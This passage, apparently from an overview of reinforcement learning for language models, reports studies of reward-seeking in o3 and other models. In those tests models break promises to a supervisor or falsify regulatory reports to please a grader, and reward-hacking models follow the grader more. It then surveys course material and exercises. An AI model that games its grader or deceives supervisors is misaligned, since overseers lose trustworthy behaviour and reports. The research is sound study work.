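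A model that learns only that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt the style because it assumes that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model a conflict. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

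gap = logit R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − logit R(grader prefers double, leadership single)

where logit R = log( R/(1 − R) ). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Logits make gaps easier to compare when R is close to 0 or 1.

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right party in nearly every test, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. One likely reason is that the original model already favoured the grader.

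Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply learn more from the documents. However, of the four sets of tasks also used to check the method, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

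Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed.

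| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour. The large gap arose because the opposite belief made it keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

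Models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards also followed the grader more than the original models did. On one coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader, at least on the tasks tested. They don't show that o3 became a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also completed the task, so the task and the reward never conflicted. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please a grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

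The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may be less sensitive on that model. The replication was a course project on a single model family.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

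*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such hypotheses quantitatively.

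A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own scoring flaw, which a model can exploit through either a habit that works only on that kind of task or general reasoning about the scorer. The general reasoning starts out 1,000 times rarer than each habit. Training has 12 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works on its task.

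| Kinds of task | Times each habit doubles | Times the general reasoning doubles | Final ratio of general reasoning to each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

Every round of training strengthens the general reasoning, but each habit is strengthened only by its own kind of task. *Physics of RL* studies a more detailed toy model and finds that reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts very rare, provided the training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of reward-seeking's initial frequency against the variety of training, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

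The calculation assumes that reasoning about the scorer carries over completely between kinds of task and that habits don't carry over at all. If every scorer overrates the same polished style, a habit of writing that way also gains from every round, so varied training gives reward-seeking no advantage over that habit.

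## Textbook reinforcement learning compared with what language model research uses

Nearly all the algorithms that train language models are policy gradient methods, but a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers these methods in only one of its seventeen chapters, about 17 of nearly 480 pages. Sutton and Barto suggest the first ten chapters as the core of a one-semester course, so a student who stops there doesn't reach policy gradients, which are in chapter 13.

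Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to current practice. Two of its 17 lectures cover language models, and in the default project students build a basic training setup for a language model and try to improve it. The table sorts the contents of the book and the course by how often language model research uses them.

| | Sutton and Barto (chapter) | Stanford's lectures |
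|---|---|---|
| Used daily | Contextual bandits (2), Markov decision processes (3), importance sampling (5), policy gradients and baselines (13) | Policy gradients, actor-critic methods, reward learning, language models |
| Useful background | Temporal-difference learning (6), multi-step estimates (7, 12), learned value functions (9), reward design (17) | Imitation learning, offline learning, off-policy actor-critic methods, multi-task learning |
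| Rarely used | Dynamic programming (4), Q-learning (6), planning (8), stable off-policy value learning (11), psychology and neuroscience (14, 15) | Q-learning, model-based methods, meta-learning, hierarchical methods, robotics |

Some of the background topics have other names in language model research. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, is a form of imitation learning.

### Why six standard topics matter less for text

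*Dynamic programming* computes the value of every state by working backwards through known transitions. It saves work when many routes lead to the same state, because it computes that state's value only once. In text, no two routes lead to the same state, because each state contains everything written so far. Working backwards would therefore require visiting every possible answer. The Bellman relation behind the method is still essential, because critics rely on it.

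*Q-learning* estimates the value of each action under the best possible policy and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

A language model is already a policy, so developers have little reason to derive one from value estimates. Taking the maximum of those estimates also tends to overstate the true value, especially with a large vocabulary. Suppose every possible next token has a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is 0.60 on average with four tokens but 0.94 with 100,000, and the update passes this error back to the previous token's estimate.

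A *replay buffer* stores past experience so that an algorithm can train on it many times. Q-learning can use old data because its target does not depend on which policy chose the action. *Algorithms*, part of OpenAI's 2018 Spinning Up tutorial, explains that such methods use data efficiently but can be brittle, since satisfying the value equations well does not guarantee a good policy. Policy gradients need samples from roughly the current policy, so language model developers usually discard answers after a few updates. The queue of slightly old answers in asynchronous training is in effect a very short replay buffer.

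The simplest *exploration bonuses* reward rarely visited states, for example by giving 1/√N on the Nth visit. Nearly every long answer a language model writes is new, so nonsense would earn the same bonus as a good answer. Hu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the bonus to accepted answers with new meanings.

*Planning* means simulating the results of possible actions before choosing one, as the Go program AlphaGo did. For a single written answer, simulation is easy because the next state is the text plus one token. Judging unfinished text and deciding which of 100,000 tokens to examine are much harder. An agent would also have to predict how a website or a user will respond. Best-of-n is nevertheless a common, simple form of planning.

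In *continuous control*, actions are real numbers, such as the force on a robot's joint. Several algorithms in Spinning Up calculate how the predicted value changes when the force increases slightly, a calculation that has no equivalent for tokens. Some familiarity with these tasks still helps in reading the original papers on generalized advantage estimation and PPO, because Schulman and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots.

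### How the problem itself differs

| | Classical reinforcement learning | Language models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Often random | A pretrained model | Early samples make sense, but the search stays near what the model already writes |
| Transitions | Often unknown and random | Known within one answer, unknown for tool replies | Training on single answers needs no model of the environment |
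| Possible actions | A few moves or forces | About 100,000 tokens | Training can't try every action |
| Reward | Usually a known rule | Often a model fitted to preferences | The scorer's errors become part of the goal |
| Length of a rollout | 250 to 3,000 actions in famous successes | Sometimes over 10,000 | A single final score gives a noisier signal |

The figures for length come from Clay and colleagues, who note that a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 actions. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because few of those actions are real choices for a pretrained model.

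Lambert distinguishes a known reward function from a learned score, and this difference matters most for reward hacking. A reward model can be wrong about which answer is better, an error that can't occur when the rules of Go determine who won.

### How much preparation a researcher needs

One view is that language model research needs only a narrow core of reinforcement learning. Wolfe's overview of reinforcement learning for language models covers almost only policy gradient algorithms and calls transition functions less relevant for these models. Lambert's course briefly reviews decision processes and value functions, then goes straight to REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that even parts of PPO are unnecessary when answers are short. On this view, a student would learn more from a month of training small language models than from a month of studying Q-learning.

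Others expect classical ideas to return as agents take on longer tasks. Wolfe plays down transition functions except for agents, because tool replies are uncertain. Agents can also reach the same situation by different routes, which makes it useful to compare or merge states. Critics and discounting become more useful too. Researchers still don't need to learn all of classical theory in advance, since they can learn a topic when a project calls for it, but someone who has never heard of an idea may not notice that it applies.

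### Markov states as a test case

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that language model research has neglected one textbook idea, the compact Markov state. The usual state for text satisfies the Markov property only because it keeps the whole history. A compact Markov state keeps only what matters for the future, such as the current grid in a Sudoku puzzle.

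They trained two small models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid that has inequality signs). After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version was given the starting board and a list of its moves, another only the current board, and a third every board and move so far. In testing, a separate model predicted the board after each move. The table gives the average share of attempts that solved the puzzle.

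| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Starting board and moves | 0.0% | 1.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | All boards and moves | 83.0% | 43.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Current board only | 86.0% | 89.7% | 79.8% |

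For Qwen3-4B, showing the boards accounts for about 75% of the total gain on Sokoban and 59% on Futoshiki, and removing the history accounts for the rest. Training on the current board also did more than sharpen what the model could already do. It raised Qwen3-4B's pass@128 on Sokoban from 28% to 81%, while training on the list of moves lowered it from 22% to 4%.

Yuan and Xie attribute the benefit of seeing the current board largely to better generalization, because the model can treat different histories as the same situation. To isolate this effect, they replaced GRPO's advantage estimates with exact ones from a puzzle solver and skipped the initial fine-tuning. On Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% with the list of moves and 64.8% with the current board. The gap shrank from 75 points to 10, so much of the original failure probably came from learning with a single final reward. Supervised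 training alone brought the move-list version to 57.9% on Futoshiki, but only to 2.2% on Sokoban.

Their theoretical argument compares how much more often the best policy reaches a situation than the current policy does. This ratio can be enormous for exact histories but much smaller for states that many histories share. Ten empty Sudoku cells, for example, can be filled correctly in 3.6 million different orders, all leading to the same grid. The cost is an error term for the model that predicts the next state:

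2 · H³ · ε

H is the number of steps, and ε is the chance of a wrong prediction. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return over 100 steps is 100. An error rate of one in 10,000 makes this term 200, so the guarantee is uninformative.

The main limitation is that the models had to give each move without reasoning first. Yuan and Xie turned off the chain of thought because a model that reasons tends to work out future boards for itself. Reasoning models normally use the chain of thought to keep track of a problem, so the experiment is weak evidence that long histories cause the limits researchers see in ordinary RLVR. It is good evidence, though, that a list of moves is a poor input for a model that must answer immediately.

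The result supports showing a coding agent the current files instead of only a list of its edits. A shorter context is a Markov state only if it keeps everything that affects later results. Compact states could also help exploits spread, because an agent that learns to cheat in one state will tend to cheat whenever it reaches that state, whatever route it took.

### What current courses teach

University courses still spend much of their time on classical methods. The spring 2026 course at Carnegie Mellon University taught value-based methods before policy gradients. The University of Washington gave three sessions to policy gradients and three to off-policy learning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) advises readers interested in language models to study eleven chapters of foundations first, including Q-learning with neural networks.

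Spinning Up was once an obvious choice for people entering AI safety. According to OpenAI's *Introduction*, it was made partly for people who asked how to start contributing to the field. OpenAI now only fixes serious bugs and plans no major updates. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, connects the older material to language models more directly. *ARENA in 12 weeks*, an unofficial guide to its exercises, puts PPO and RLHF in the same week, so students first learn the PPO update on ordinary rollouts and then apply it to generated tokens.

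| Resource | Reinforcement learning covered | Share on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning Up | Six policy-learning algorithms for small networks | None of the implementations |
| ARENA | PPO, then RLHF | RLHF, alongside separate material on interpretability and evaluations |
| Lambert's book and course | Policy gradients, PPO, GRPO and reward models | Nearly everything |
| Murphy's overview | Value-based, policy-based, model-based and multi-agent methods | One chapter of seven, about 26 pages |
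| Stanford | Most major families of methods | Two of 17 lectures, plus the default project |

Lambert's RLHF Book is the most direct starting point for research on reward hacking, and it comes with code and example model outputs from different training stages. Murphy is more useful as a reference for classical topics that come up later. Someone who wants a textbook foundation without a full course could read Sutton and Barto's chapters 3, 6 and 13.

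### Matching knowledge to the work

| Work | Learn first | Can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a reward model | Bradley-Terry scores, best-of-n, KL divergence, over-optimization | Critics and clipping |
| Building tasks and checkers for agents | States, episodes, reward shaping, the odds of sampling an exploit | Trust regions |
| Testing whether models seek reward | The policy gradient, the meanings of "reward", credit for reasoning tokens | Advantage estimation in detail |
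| Running an existing training recipe | Advantages, importance ratios, KL penalties, entropy | Q-learning and planning |
| Changing a training algorithm | All of the above with derivations, plus temporal-difference learning and off-policy bias | Continuous control |

An auditor can find many of a reward model's flaws by sampling answers and reading the ones it scores highest, without training a policy. Changing an algorithm takes more theory because incorrect code, such as a k1 penalty in the loss, often runs without errors, and only a derivation or a careful test reveals the mistake.

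### Three exercises with known results

Each exercise takes a few dozen lines of Python and no language model.

#### Over-optimize a noisy scorer

A simulation can draw each answer's true quality from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then add independent noise from the same distribution to get the proxy reward. It then picks the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n and averages the results over at least 1,000 repetitions. With n = 100, the average proxy reward should be about 3.55 and the average quality about 1.77. With n = 10,000, the average quality should rise to about 2.72.

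If the noise instead comes from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, average quality rises at first but falls back to nearly zero by n = 10,000. This happens because the selected answers are mostly those with the largest errors.

#### Test two KL penalties

Give the answers in the three-answer example separate logits and start from the reference probabilities. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 1, apply this update 1,000 times:

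z_i ← z_i + p_i · ( f_i − average f ), where f_i = r_i − β · log( p_i/π_ref,i )

The average of f is weighted by the current probabilities p. The honest, weak and exploiting answers should end at 0.795, 0.121 and 0.084. Start again with the average gradient that k3 in the loss produces:

z_i ← z_i + p_i · ( r_i − J ) − β · ( p_i − π_ref,i )

The probabilities should now end at 0.347, 0.096 and 0.557.

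#### Open a combination lock

Yuan and Xie use a lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one returns it to the start. A policy that chooses at random needs 2,046 actions on average to open the lock.

The reward is now −1 for every action except the one that opens the lock. If dynamic programming starts with all values at zero and updates every position at once, it should reach the correct value of −9 for the first position after nine sweeps.

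Q-learning can use a table indexed by position or one indexed by all the actions so far. If each attempt ends after ten actions, the first table has 10 rows and the second has up to 1,023. In Yuan and Xie's version with small neural networks, the agent that saw its position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw only its past actions had still not learned it after 800,000.

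The lock also shows why a pretrained starting policy helps. Suppose each attempt has ten actions and earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock. A random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 99.2% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no success and produce no update. If the starting policy chooses correctly 90% of the time at each position, 35% of attempts succeed, and only 3.2% of groups contain no success.
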